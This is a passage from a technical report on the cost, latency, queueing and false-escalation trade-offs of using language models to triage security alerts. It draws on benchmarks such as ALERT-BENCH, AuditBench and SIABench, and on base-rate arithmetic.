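Prompt caching can also reduce the cost of input. The provider stores its processing of a prompt and reuses it when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. According to its price list for the GPT-6 models, OpenAI charges 25% more than the normal input price for text it stores and a tenth of the normal price for text it reuses. Storing text therefore saves money on average if the chance of reusing it is more than about 28%. In the example with five searches, perfect caching would cut the cost of the input by about 60%.

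Caching lowers the total bill by a smaller percentage than the input bill, because it doesn't reduce the cost of output. On the 80/20 split, output accounts for half of the bill with GPT-4.1 and 56% with GPT-6 Astra, so a 60% saving on input would reduce the total by 26% to 30%. Canale paid $0.20 for 169 triage calls to a small Gemini model in one run and $0.14 for the same calls in another, and attributes the difference to caching. Repeating the same calls made this a favourable case for caching, since a SOC's alerts don't repeat word for word.

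Caching also lowers the cost of some forms of review more than others. Same-context review is cheap because it adds a question to the end of a transcript that the provider has already processed, but it made verdicts worse on ALERT-BENCH. A separate critic has its own instructions, and if these come first, its prompt starts differently from the investigator's and the provider can't reuse any of the earlier processing. A developer can fix this by putting the shared evidence first and the critic's instructions last.

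### What current prices do to the bill

The table below applies OpenAI's list prices to the token counts from ALERT-BENCH, assuming no caching and the same 80/20 split. GPT-6 Astra is a frontier model that has since been followed by GPT-6.2 Astra, and GPT-6 Luna is the smallest model in its family.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Direct-Prompt, per alert | AIDA, per alert | AIDA's extra cost for 10,000 alerts |
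|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | $2 / $8 | $0.016 | $0.109 | $930 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $0.091 | $0.611 | $5,200 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.018 | $0.122 | $1,040 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.0009 | $0.006 | $52 |

The choice of model affects cost more than the choice of procedure. AIDA costs just under seven times as much as Direct-Prompt on any of these models, while Astra costs 100 times as much as Luna for the same tokens. Running all of AIDA on Luna would be cheaper than running Direct-Prompt on GPT-4.1.

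These figures are probably too low for newer models. GPT-4.1 doesn't reason before it answers, whereas the GPT-6 models can write long hidden chains of reasoning, which OpenAI bills as output. If the reasoning doubled the output, AIDA on Astra would cost $0.95 per alert. But a model that reasons well by itself might need fewer calls.

Prices don't show whether a small model is good enough. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on questions about malware incidents, using logs that software had already filtered. Claude Sonnet 4, at $0.12 per analysis, and DeepSeek V3, at $0.008, both found everything they were supposed to find. The test covered only four incidents, all of them real infections, so it provides little evidence about false escalations. But it suggests that a SOC should test cheap models before paying for an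 expensive one.

Prices also change quickly. According to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on July 30, 2026. A procedure that is too expensive one quarter may be affordable the next, so the token counts stay useful longer than the dollar figures.

An organisation can also run a small model on its own hardware, which replaces the charge per token with a fixed cost. Canale compared a 4-billion-parameter model on a rented GPU with calls to Gemini 4. The GPU cost about $190 for two days, however much work it did, while the calls cost about $2 because only about 160 alerts reached Gemini. At those rates, the GPU becomes cheaper above roughly 7,600 alerts a day, which the running example exceeds. Canale's triage makes one call per alert. If a procedure made several, the GPU would become cheaper at fewer alerts a day.

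### Buying more reasoning effort

Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering, so a SOC can get extra reasoning without changing its procedure. In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, reported testing Anthropic and OpenAI models in 66 combinations of model and effort setting.

The models had to use ordinary command-line tools to decide whether a set of logs was real or synthetic. The logs came from a generator that Talos had built and covered six hours at an imaginary company, with 80,054 records in 20 formats. Each panel had four reviewers with different instructions, such as "threat hunter" and "network forensics analyst", and Talos aimed to run five panels for each setting. Each reviewer gave a score from 0 for certainly real to 100 for certainly synthetic. All the logs were synthetic, so a higher score was better. The table shows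 the ten settings with the highest median scores. Time and cost are for a complete panel, including failed attempts.

| Model | Effort | Median score | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Low | 73.00 | 5.8 | $5.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Medium | 81.50 | 11.9 | $15.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 87.25 | 16.9 | $28.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | XHigh | 92.75 | 24.7 | $38.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Max | 90.00 | 31.5 | $53.88 |
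| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ultra | 96.25 | 33.7 | $55.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Low | 65.00 | 4.7 | $2.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Max | 66.00 | 28.3 | $18.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Ultra | 58.75 | 23.2 | $18.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Low | 58.25 | 3.2 | $0.39 |

Sol's score mostly rose with effort, but the cost per additional point increased from about $1.15 between low and medium to $4.84 between XHigh and Ultra. Sol scored lower at Max than at XHigh, even though Max cost $15 more. Terra gained one point between low and Max for nearly eight times the cost, then lost seven at Ultra. Luna's score fell at every step, so its cheapest setting was its best. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gained eight points from medium to high and lost 9.5 from high to XHigh.

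At some settings, the models often failed to produce a usable answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no formatting failures at low and medium effort, but it broke the required format in 10 of 27 attempts at high effort and 15 of 29 at max, and it never completed a panel at max. Claude Sonnet 5 lost no attempts to safety refusals at low or medium effort but lost five at max. In a triage pipeline, each such failure means paying for a retry or passing the alert to a person.

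The test is only loosely related to triage. Spotting synthetic logs uses similar tools, but nobody had to decide whether an alert was an attack, and each panel examined six hours of logs from a whole company, whereas a triage agent examines one alert. Talos also included no real logs, so a reviewer who called everything synthetic would have scored 100, and one who became more cautious after thinking longer would have lost points without necessarily reasoning worse. Each setting had at most five panels, so small differences may be noise; Luna's five panels at low effort ranged from 46 to 74. A higher effort setting gives the model more room to think but doesn't require it to consider a rival explanation. The test does support Talos's advice to measure every effort setting before using it, since the relation between spending and quality differed even among three models from the same family.

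### Making the reasoning shorter

If output is half of the bill, shortening the chain of reasoning should save money. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a system called AIDR to test this in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*. A language model first explains the correct label of each training alert in 10 to 15 steps. The software then estimates how strongly each step affects the probability of that label, and keeps the three to five steps with the most effect per token. Smaller models learn to imitate these shortened explanations. In use, a model in the cloud uses about four tokens to choose a category for the alert, and a specialist model for that category does the rest of the triage on the organisation's own machines.

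| | Long reasoning | AIDR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the risk level | 90.1% | 94.2% |
| False-positive rate | 12.5% | 9.8% |
| Seconds per alert | 3.89 | 2.31 |
| Tokens, relative to long reasoning | 100% | 71% |

The saving in tokens is 29%, although the paper also cites a figure of 68%. AIDR also has specialist models, which the long-reasoning system lacks, so its higher accuracy doesn't show that short reasoning is better. When Zhao and colleagues removed only the specialists, accuracy was 88.5%, slightly below long reasoning, and each alert took 2.75 seconds. Shortening the chain alone therefore seems to save almost 30% of the time and lower accuracy by a point or two. That could be a good trade, but it is risky for alternative-hypothesis reasoning. A step that raises a rival explanation and then rules it out may count as padding under the selection rule, and Zhao and colleagues don't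 report how many such steps survived.

*Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the security company CrowdStrike trained to reason about alerts from Windows computers. The researchers used 388,336 alerts that analysts had labelled over eight weeks. The 30-billion-parameter model learned first from its own correct explanations, then from a reward for each correct verdict. A second model of the same size used the alert, the reasoning and the verdict to estimate how likely the verdict was to be correct. The researchers compared this approach with a model trained to give only a label. They set thresholds at which at least 98% of "harmless" verdicts and 99% of "malicious" verdicts should be correct. Software could then close the "harmless" alerts that met the threshold without review.

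| | Label only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless alerts recognised above the threshold | 21.8% | 64.8% |
| Attacks recognised above the threshold | 34.7% | 53.0% |

These gains are large, and the model's answers became shorter for the first 5,000 of the 8,000 steps of reward training while its accuracy rose. Training can therefore make each alert cheaper to triage, though it costs a lot up front. But the reasoning system still writes an explanation and has a second model read it, while the label-only system writes a single word. Khanna and colleagues also reached similar accuracy much more cheaply by searching automatically for better instructions, without training the model. The best instructions reached 87.5% on the validation alerts, against 87.7% for the finished reasoning model. Khanna and colleagues rejected them as rigid numerical rules that gave analysts no useful explanation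 and seemed likely to break.

CrowdStrike sells automated triage, so it has an interest in favourable results, and its two accounts of this work differ on how accurate the system was in testing. The threshold for closing alerts automatically was meant to ensure that 98% of the "harmless" verdicts above it were correct. It met that target on the validation alerts, but on the test alerts, from the following week, only 90.8% of those verdicts were correct. The paper reports this drop, but CrowdStrike's summary for customers, *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, omits it and labels the test results as "98% FP precision". A SOC that relied on the summary would expect 20 of every 1,000 automatically closed alerts to be malicious, while the paper's test results imply about 92.

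### How long one alert takes

In general, the cost of triaging an alert is the total cost of all the calls, while the delay is the total time taken by the slowest chain of dependent calls. Dependent calls have to run in sequence. An agent has to read the last search result before choosing its next search, a critic needs a verdict to challenge, and a judge has to wait for the critic. Self-Consistency's three investigations are independent, so running them in parallel takes only as long as the slowest one, though the SOC still pays for all three.

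A developer can save time by running parts of the search for rival explanations in parallel. For the burst of mail logins, three calls could check for signs of a reconnecting mail client, an approved script and a stolen password at the same time, and a fourth could compare the findings. If each call took four seconds, the alert would take 8 seconds instead of 16. A separate challenge can't save time this way because it responds to a finished verdict.

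Each of these arrangements usually adds little delay compared with the rest of the process. Canale measured 0.9 seconds per alert for a small Gemini model and 6.1 for Gemini 4, with one call each. AIDA took 12.7 seconds, including an average of 4.3 searches. All of these times are short compared with the five minutes that Google's triage agent waits before starting.

Human analysts take longer still, though estimates vary widely. Zhao and colleagues say the time available for an alert is typically one to five minutes, the running example uses 15 minutes, and Khanna and colleagues estimate around an hour per review but don't give a source. Even if an analyst took only one minute, AIDA would be almost five times as fast. Zhao and colleagues also set a limit of two to three seconds per alert so that triage can keep up with incoming alerts, but keeping up also depends on how many alerts the system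 can process at once.

### Queues

In the running example, an alert arrives every 8.64 seconds on average. If each takes 12.7 seconds to investigate, the SOC needs about 1.5 workers (12.7 / 8.64) to keep up, where each worker runs one investigation at a time. If alerts arrive three times as fast, it needs 4.4.

Those figures are minimums, and a SOC that provided only the minimum would build up long queues. Alerts arrive irregularly and some take longer than others. When workers are idle part of the time, they use the quiet moments to clear the backlog from busy ones. The closer they are to full capacity, the fewer quiet moments there are, and the longer each backlog lasts. The standard formula for a single worker, with random arrivals and randomly varying investigation times, is

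$$\text{average wait} = \text{investigation time} \times \frac{u}{1-u}$$

where u is the share of the time that the worker is busy. With investigations of 12.7 seconds:

| Share of time busy | Average wait before the investigation starts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 13 seconds |
| 80% | 51 seconds |
| 90% | 1.9 minutes |
| 95% | 4.0 minutes |
| 99% | 21 minutes |

The same thing happens with several workers, though less severely. At the normal rate, two workers would be busy 73% of the time and an alert would wait 15 seconds on average. A third worker would cut the wait to two seconds. At triple the normal rate, the average wait would be 16 seconds with five workers and three seconds with six.

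Three workers can process about 850 alerts an hour. If alerts arrived at triple the normal rate, or 1,250 an hour, the backlog would grow by 400 every hour. After one hour, a new alert would wait 28 minutes. Once the rate returned to normal, the workers would need another 55 minutes to catch up.

With a hosted model, adding workers is easy because the provider charges by the token whether the calls run one at a time or together. The limits are how many tokens per minute the provider allows and how many searches the SIEM can handle. At triple the normal rate, AIDA would use about 700,000 tokens and 90 searches a minute. A SOC that runs the model on its own hardware has to buy enough for the busiest periods and leave some of it idle the rest of the time.

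Canale tested what happens when events arrive faster than detection software can process them. The software was not a language model. Letting events queue preserved every detection, but the software fell hours or days behind. Discarding the excess kept the delay to about a minute but missed attacks. Discarding only the least useful logs missed almost no attacks, but couldn't prevent a long delay once the remaining events exceeded capacity. A triage system faces a similar choice, and identifying an attack correctly after hours of delay may be little better than dismissing it.

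### Racing the attacker

The usual measure of an attacker's speed is breakout time, the time between first getting into a network and moving to a second machine. Containing an intrusion is much easier before that point. In its annual threat report, CrowdStrike (2026) says that criminal groups took an average of 29 minutes in 2025, 65% faster than in 2024, and that the fastest breakout took 27 seconds.

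AIDA's 12.7 seconds are less than 1% of the average attacker's breakout time. An analyst's 15 minutes take up half of it, and an hour's review would finish too late. A queue for the model can cause as much delay as a slow analyst, since the 28-minute wait in the example above is nearly the whole breakout time. For the fastest attacker, 12.7 seconds is almost half of the breakout time, but any procedure that ends with a person reading the alert would be too slow even without that delay, and only software that acts on its own verdict could respond soon enough.

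Canale simulated that option on 73 attacks. Under one policy, a person reviewed every alert after a delay drawn from a distribution based on working hours. Under the other, the software isolated the affected account or machine as soon as the model classified an alert as malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8. It closed alerts that the model classified as benign and sent the rest to a person.

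| | Person reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained (of 73) | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews by people per day | 76 | 6 |
| Automatic actions per day | none | 16, of which 2 wrong |

Automatic containment had a median time about 20 minutes shorter but contained roughly half as many attacks, because the model also closed alerts about real ones. The medians cover different sets of attacks, so the time difference may partly reflect which attacks the model recognised. Wrong actions were also disruptive, and one isolated an engineer who was dealing with an incident. Raising the required confidence to 0.95 reduced the total to 14 actions a day, including 1.3 wrong ones.

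The simulation didn't include a separate challenge, but it helps estimate how much time one would add. Spending 13 more seconds challenging each isolation would lengthen the median time to contain by about 2%. At AIDA's cost per alert with GPT-4.1, challenging all 16 actions would cost less than $2 a day. If that prevented even one wrongful isolation a week, it would probably save more than it cost. Challenging the model's dismissals would involve many more alerts, but that is where the automatic policy missed attacks.

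### Attackers can spend the money too

All these estimates assume that the number of alerts doesn't depend on the triage system. But anyone who can trigger alerts can make the SOC pay for investigating them. Scanning a public website costs an outsider almost nothing and can raise thousands of alerts. Another 10,000 alerts would cost $1,090 with AIDA on GPT-4.1, or about $6,100 on GPT-6 Astra, and occupy 35 hours of worker time. Under Direct-Prompt, the same alerts would cost $160 on GPT-4.1. More thorough investigation therefore makes each unwanted alert more expensive. Systems that can extend an investigation are more exposed, since an alert that seems hard to settle could take AIDA through three rounds instead of one. Long text in fields the attacker controls also adds to the input of every call that reads it.

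A spending limit controls the budget, but once the SOC reaches it, further alerts have to wait, go straight to analysts or receive a cheaper investigation. Some of those alerts may come from a real intrusion by the attacker who caused the flood of alerts. Grouping repeated alerts before they reach the model would remove much of this cost, because most alerts from a scan are nearly identical.

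## Why can it send more harmless activity to analysts?

Harmless alerts so outnumber attack-related ones that escalating even a slightly larger share of them fills the analysts' queue with false alarms. Considering alternative explanations can increase that share because attacks are hard to rule out, and a model that has to look for objections will often find one. The effect depends largely on which verdicts the system challenges, since challenging a dismissal can only add escalations and challenging an escalation can only remove them. ALERT-BENCH tested such challenges directly and found that false escalations rose under some procedures and fell under others. Most of the other evidence comes from triage models that were not required to consider alternative explanations.

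### The base rate

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, uses a medical test to explain the underlying problem. The test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive by mistake far outnumber the sick. Most people guess a much higher figure because they commit the base-rate fallacy, which means they overlook how rare the disease is.

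Axelsson then imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector caught all 20 and raised a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it raised a false alarm on one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. The detection rate matters much less. At the lower false-alarm rate, a detector that caught only 70% of the intrusion records would still have 58% of its alarms be real. More than 20 years later, Erbacher (2022) revisited the argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and concluded that the warning still holds and that it is still unclear how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be.

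Triage starts from a better position than Axelsson's detector because detection rules have already filtered out most harmless log records. Even so, the running example has 199 harmless alerts for every attack-related one. If r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r}{r + 199f}$$

The table assumes that triage catches 95% of the attack-related alerts. The last column uses ALERT-BENCH's base rate for comparison.

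| False-positive rate | False escalations a day | Precision at a 0.5% base rate | Precision at an 18% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 83% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 49% | 98% |
| 1% | 100 | 32% | 95% |
| 2% | 199 | 19% | 91% |
| 5% | 498 | 9% | 81% |
| 10% | 995 | 5% | 68% |

Raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 2% adds about 100 escalations a day and cuts precision from 32% to 19%. At ALERT-BENCH's base rate, the same change lowers precision by only four points, so a benchmark with many attacks makes over-escalation look like a minor problem. Better recall can't make up for the lost precision, because catching every attack at a 2% false-positive rate would raise precision only from 19% to 20%. For at least half of the escalations to be real attacks, the false-positive rate would have to stay below about 0.48%. Canale sets a stricter standard and judges each detection pipeline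 by how many attacks it finds with at most ten false positives a day.

### Evidence that fits both explanations

The base rate also limits how much a single piece of evidence should change a verdict. Before any investigation, the odds that an alert in the running example is attack-related are 1 to 199. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the probability of seeing the evidence if there is an attack, divided by the probability of seeing it if the explanation is harmless.

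Suppose 90% of password thieves work from an address inside the network, and so do 90% of legitimate users. An internal address then multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.9/0.9, or 1, so the chance of an attack stays at 0.5%. Ten such facts would also leave it at 0.5%, even if they looked suspicious when listed together.

Evidence that is five times as probable under an attack raises the chance of an attack from about 0.5% to 2.5%. But a model that lists "attack" and "harmless" side by side might start by treating them as equally likely, and then the same evidence would raise the chance to 83%. A model that divides its belief evenly among three kinds of attack and one harmless explanation will start with a 75% chance of an attack. Dhami et al. note that ACH departs from Bayes' rule when some hypotheses are much more likely than others at the start, which is normal in triage. It is unclear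 how often language models make this mistake with alerts.

A SOC could reduce the risk by giving the model the history of the detection rule that raised the alert. For example, all 433 successful mail logins in the ALERT-BENCH sample were harmless, so an alert from that rule needs strong evidence before an attack becomes likely. But a rule's history is a poor guide to new kinds of attack, so a low base rate shouldn't decide the verdict by itself.

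At $15 per review, escalating an alert with a 2.5% chance of being an attack is still worthwhile if a missed attack costs more than about $600. Analyst time is wasted when alerts are escalated without evidence that changes those odds. Suppose triage catches 95% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1%. Of the 9,853 alerts it dismisses each day, 2.5 on average are attack-related. If a badly designed challenge reversed 100 of these dismissals a day at random, it would catch one more attack-related alert about every 39 days, at a cost of roughly $59,000 in analyst time.

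### An attacker who hides

ACH favours the hypothesis with the fewest contradictions, and it's always possible to suppose that an attacker is hiding. In the matrix for the seven mail logins, nothing contradicts theft if we suppose that the thief has had the password for a month and works from the user's own laptop.

Each of these assumptions makes the explanation less likely. Suppose that 0.5% of such bursts come from thieves, that one thief in ten has had the password for a month, and that one in ten of those thieves uses the owner's laptop. This version of the theft hypothesis would then account for one burst in 20,000. The matrix counts only contradictions with the evidence, not how unlikely a hypothesis is, so the theft hypothesis scores zero, the same as the reconnecting mail client.

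A system that dismissed alerts only when something contradicted an attack would escalate a lot of harmless activity. Even if its searches found a contradiction for 95% of harmless alerts, analysts in the running example would still receive almost 500 harmless alerts a day. An intelligence analyst with one important question to answer can follow Heuer's advice to keep a possible deception open, but a SOC has to answer thousands of less important questions every day. AIDA's judge avoids the problem because it can dismiss an alert after a sufficiently complete investigation, even if nothing has ruled out an attack.

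### A model that has to object

A critic has its own false-alarm rate, as any detector does. If its instructions require an objection, it will object to correct verdicts as well as wrong ones, and far more verdicts are correct than wrong.

In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called AuditBench and found that logs contain plenty of material for objections. AuditBench has 51 scenarios of attacks or ordinary activity on Windows and Linux machines. About half come from the researchers' own simulations and the rest from OpTC, a public dataset released by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In one of the benchmark's four tasks, triage, a model reads the logs around an alert and decides whether they show an attack. The other three tasks are finding how an attacker kept access to a machine,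 moved to another machine, or stole data.

Anand and colleagues examined the 19 false positives that at least four of the five models shared. In 18 of them, the models' explanations relied heavily on names, such as a script called "invis.vbs" or a scheduled task called "clear_logs". In 17, they cited the order of events, such as which program had started which. Harmless administrative scripts often have odd names and run in unusual sequences, so these observations are weak evidence of an attack. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that four of the 19 cases were hard to label without more context, including one in which someone had disabled system integrity checks.

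Longer logs also gave the models more to be suspicious about. The benchmark splits logs into sections, and the share of harmless sections that Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged in the triage task rose with their length:

| Log lines per section | Harmless sections flagged |
|---|---|
| 200 | 26 of 39 |
| 400 | 18 of 21 |
| 800 | 10 of 11 |
| 1,600 | 7 of 7 |

These models were prompted to look for attacks, not to challenge a verdict, so the results only indirectly support the idea that a critic will object too often. ALERT-BENCH tested critics directly. False escalations rose when the critic made the final decision, but in the full system the critic rated almost all of its objections as weak. A critic can therefore report that it has no serious objection if its instructions allow it and the system takes the rating into account.

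### Where "uncertain" verdicts go

Considering a rival explanation may leave a model undecided. If the SOC sends undecided cases to analysts, they add to the queue just as "malicious" verdicts do. In the Google workflow described earlier, a person checks "false positive" verdicts of low or medium confidence, so considering a rival explanation could send an alert to a person just by lowering the model's confidence.

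Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, measured how often models remain undecided. They took logs from two half-hour periods on the same simulated web server, one during an attack and one without. For each period, they invented an alert that said only "Suspicious behaviour". In the baseline, a model received the alert and a summary of the network logs and gave a verdict. In the workflow, one model call chose searches and another summarised the results. A final call could answer "malicious", "benign" or "uncertain", or ask for one more round of searching. Its instructions allowed "malicious" or "benign" only when its confidence was high.

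The researchers ran four models 100 times on each period. These are the results for the harmless one:

| Model | Baseline: uncertain | Workflow: uncertain | Workflow: malicious | Workflow: runs with a second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86 | 10 | 1 | 75 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 | 48 | 0 | 35 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 100 | 0 | 98 |
| Qwen3 30B | 37 | 14 | 1 | 0 |

Only two of the 400 workflow runs ended in a "malicious" verdict, a false-positive rate of 0.5%, but the rate rises to 43.5% if "uncertain" verdicts also go to analysts. Eilertsen and colleagues argue that avoiding wrong verdicts matters more than reducing uncertainty, because an automated system can still save time by handling the cases it is sure about. GPT-5-mini would have saved no time on harmless cases because, as Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* points out,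 its answers would send every false alarm to a person.

The workflow didn't cause GPT-5-mini's caution about harmless activity, since the model also called every harmless run uncertain in the baseline. It called every attack run uncertain there too, so its verdicts couldn't help an analyst tell them apart. With the workflow, it still called every harmless run uncertain but called every attack run malicious, so dismissing the uncertain cases would have produced no errors. A SOC couldn't safely adopt that rule on this evidence, because the 100 runs repeat a single case and the model might also have been uncertain about a less obvious attack.

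GPT-5-mini requested a second round of evidence in 98 of the 100 harmless runs and was still uncertain every time. This shows how hard it can be to rule out an attack, although none of the steps required the models to test a rival explanation.

### Treating moderate suspicion as an attack

AuditBench measures more directly what happens when unresolved doubt leads to escalation. Its models rated activity as low, medium or high suspicion, and Anand and colleagues normally counted only "high" as a detected attack. They then rescored the same answers, counting "medium" as well. The table shows the triage results for logs in a compact format that lists which program acted on which file or connection. Some counts were reconstructed from the published rates.

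| Model | Attacks caught (of 10), "high" only → with "medium" | Harmless log sections flagged (of 166), "high" only → with "medium" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7 → 10 | 12 → 50 |
| GPT-5 | 10 → 10 | 15 → 62 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10 → 10 | 24 → 134 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 → 10 | 133 → 146 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 → 10 | 134 → 148 |

With the broader definition, the five models together caught three more attacks and flagged 222 more harmless sections. These totals make the definition look worse than it is, because four of the models had already caught all ten attacks without it. The scoring also made attacks easy to catch, because an attack counted as caught if a model flagged any section of its scenario.

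On the other three tasks, where the models had missed more, the broader definition sometimes helped. It raised GPT-5's detection of movement between machines by 29 percentage points and improved its F1 score. GPT-5 also did better on raw logs in all four tasks. In triage, GPT-5 caught all three attacks, where it had previously missed one, and produced no new false positives. But F1 fell for most models and tasks.

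Axelsson explains that a detector that labels more events as intrusions will catch more real ones but also raise more false alarms. Changing the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. To reduce both, a challenge has to find new evidence or interpret existing evidence better, as AIDA's critic did when it found that every successful login carried the label the investigator had treated as suspicious.

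AuditBench also includes a weak form of forced alternatives. Anand and colleagues wrote two versions of each prompt, and the second asked for more deliberation. The published example of the second version, for the data-theft task, tells the model to write down evidence for and against an attack before reaching a verdict. On that task, the second version raised F1 for all four models tested on the compact logs, including from 0.12 to 0.62 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.04 to 0.40 for Llama 4 Maverick. Across the benchmark, most of the second version's gains came from fewer false positives. Asking for evidence against an attack may have contributed, but the second version also described the attackers' methods in more detail and told the model to ignore system files. Anand and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to details like these.

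For triage, they found no similar details to add, and the results were mixed. F1 rose from 0.17 to 0.45 for Llama 4 Maverick and stayed at 0.48 for GPT-5 mini, but fell from 0.22 to 0.13 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.14 to 0.13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompts also differed in several other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deliberation either.

### Strong models that rarely over-escalate

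Some models make few false escalations when the task is simpler. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* introduced SIABench, a benchmark whose triage part has 135 alerts from two public collections of recorded network traffic. The researchers split the recordings into pieces of about 10,000 packets and ran two standard intrusion detectors on them to generate the alerts. For each alert, a model examined the recording with command-line tools and decided whether the alert was a true or a false positive, with no "uncertain" option.

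| Model | Attacks missed (of 55) | False escalations (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 34 |

GPT-5 caught 52 of the 55 attacks without making any false escalations. GPT-4o-mini made false escalations and also missed more attacks. Using a language model for triage therefore doesn't always lead to over-escalation. However, the researchers didn't require the models to consider alternative explanations, so the test doesn't show whether GPT-5 would have stayed as accurate if it had to argue against its own dismissals.

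Eighty harmless alerts are also too few to establish that a model's false-positive rate is as low as a SOC needs. A model with a true rate of 3.7% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes on 80 alerts, yet in the running example it would send analysts about 370 harmless alerts a day. A model would have to judge about 620 harmless alerts without error to establish with 95% confidence that its rate is below 0.48%, the level at which half of the escalations would be real. This problem is easy to miss at SIABench's base rate of 41%, where even a 3.7% false-positive rate would leave more than 90% of escalations real.

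GPT-5 flagged 9% of harmless sections on AuditBench even when only "high" suspicion counted. The two benchmarks differ in their logs, prompts and scoring, so it's hard to say why the rate was so much higher on AuditBench. A SOC would need to measure the rate on its own alerts.

### Doubting dismissals and doubting escalations

The effect of a challenge step depends on which verdicts are challenged. Suppose again that triage catches 95% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1%, and that a critic reverses half of the wrong verdicts it reviews and 1% of the correct ones. The table shows daily averages for the running example.

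| Verdicts challenged | Number of challenges | Attacks caught (of 50) | False escalations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 47.5 | 100 | 32% |
| Dismissals only | 9,853 | 48.8 | 198 | 20% |
| Escalations only | 147 | 47.0 | 50 | 49% |
| All | 10,000 | 48.3 | 148 | 25% |

The critic is equally accurate in every row. Challenging dismissals doubles the false escalations because almost all of the 9,853 dismissals are correct, so overturning even 1% of them sends many more harmless alerts to analysts. Challenging escalations halves the false escalations, but it also dismisses an attack-related alert about every two days. If a missed attack does serious damage, those dismissals could matter more than the reduction in false escalations.

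In ALERT-BENCH, reconsidering verdicts increased false escalations in one system and reduced them in another. Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations and made more false escalations, while AIDA's critic and judge reversed only escalations and left fewer false ones. This happened even though AIDA's unequal standards of proof should have pushed the judge towards escalation. Tsegai and colleagues had given the investigator similar instructions, so it already leaned towards escalation, and most of its remaining mistakes were false escalations.

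Challenging dismissals is more useful when triage misses many attacks. If triage missed 40% of them, as Direct-Prompt did on ALERT-BENCH, the same critic would catch ten more attack-related alerts a day and add about 100 false escalations. Each additional alert caught would cost about $160 in analyst time, compared with about $1,200 when triage catches 95% of attacks.

A SOC therefore needs to know whether its model tends to miss attacks or raise false alarms before deciding which verdicts to challenge. The triage model in Canale's experiments removed 90% of the false positives it was given but also 31–44% of the attacks, so challenging its dismissals could have caught many mistakes. On AuditBench's triage task, Gemini 2.5 Pro instead flagged four-fifths of the harmless sections and caught all ten attacks, so challenging its dismissals could only have added false alarms.

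## What do extra false escalations do to human analysts?

Extra false escalations take up analysts' time, and they may also make analysts worse at recognising real attacks. The cost of that time is easy to estimate. In the running example, a one-point rise in the false-positive rate costs more than AIDA's extra tokens at GPT-4.1's prices. The effect on their judgement is less certain, because the best experiments are small and used alarms that no language model had filtered.

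### The parts of alert fatigue

"Alert fatigue" is a loose name for what happens to people who handle too many alerts, most of them harmless. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a survey of 119 publications, give it a formal definition. A SOC has alert fatigue when at least one of these quantities exceeds what it can tolerate:

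- the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious
- the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision
- the fall in analysts' accuracy since the start of the shift, Q(0) − Q(t), where Q(t) is their accuracy after t hours

False escalations could produce these symptoms in different ways. Analysts may have too little time for each alert, they may stop trusting alarms that are usually false, or they may overlook attacks because attacks are rare. Hiring more analysts would give them more time for each alert, but attacks would still be rare.

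A shortage of time alone can make analysts miss attack-related alerts. Suppose the SOC in the running example has five analysts who each spend eight hours a day on reviews, enough for 160 escalations. If triage catches 95% of attack-related alerts with a false-positive rate of 1%, it sends them 147 escalations a day, and they can review them all. At 2% it sends 247, and 87 get no review. If the analysts choose at random, they never see about 17 of the 47.5 attack-related alerts that triage caught. Even if triage caught all 50 attack-related alerts, the analysts would still reach only about 32 of them. They would miss fewer if they reviewed the most suspicious alerts first, provided the model's confidence is a good guide to which alerts are attack-related.

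Analysts under this pressure take shortcuts. Ndichu and colleagues list suppressing whole classes of alert with blanket rules, skimming by severity, and relying too much on the severity scores that tools assign. An attacker can exploit any of these shortcuts by triggering only the kinds of alert that analysts ignore.

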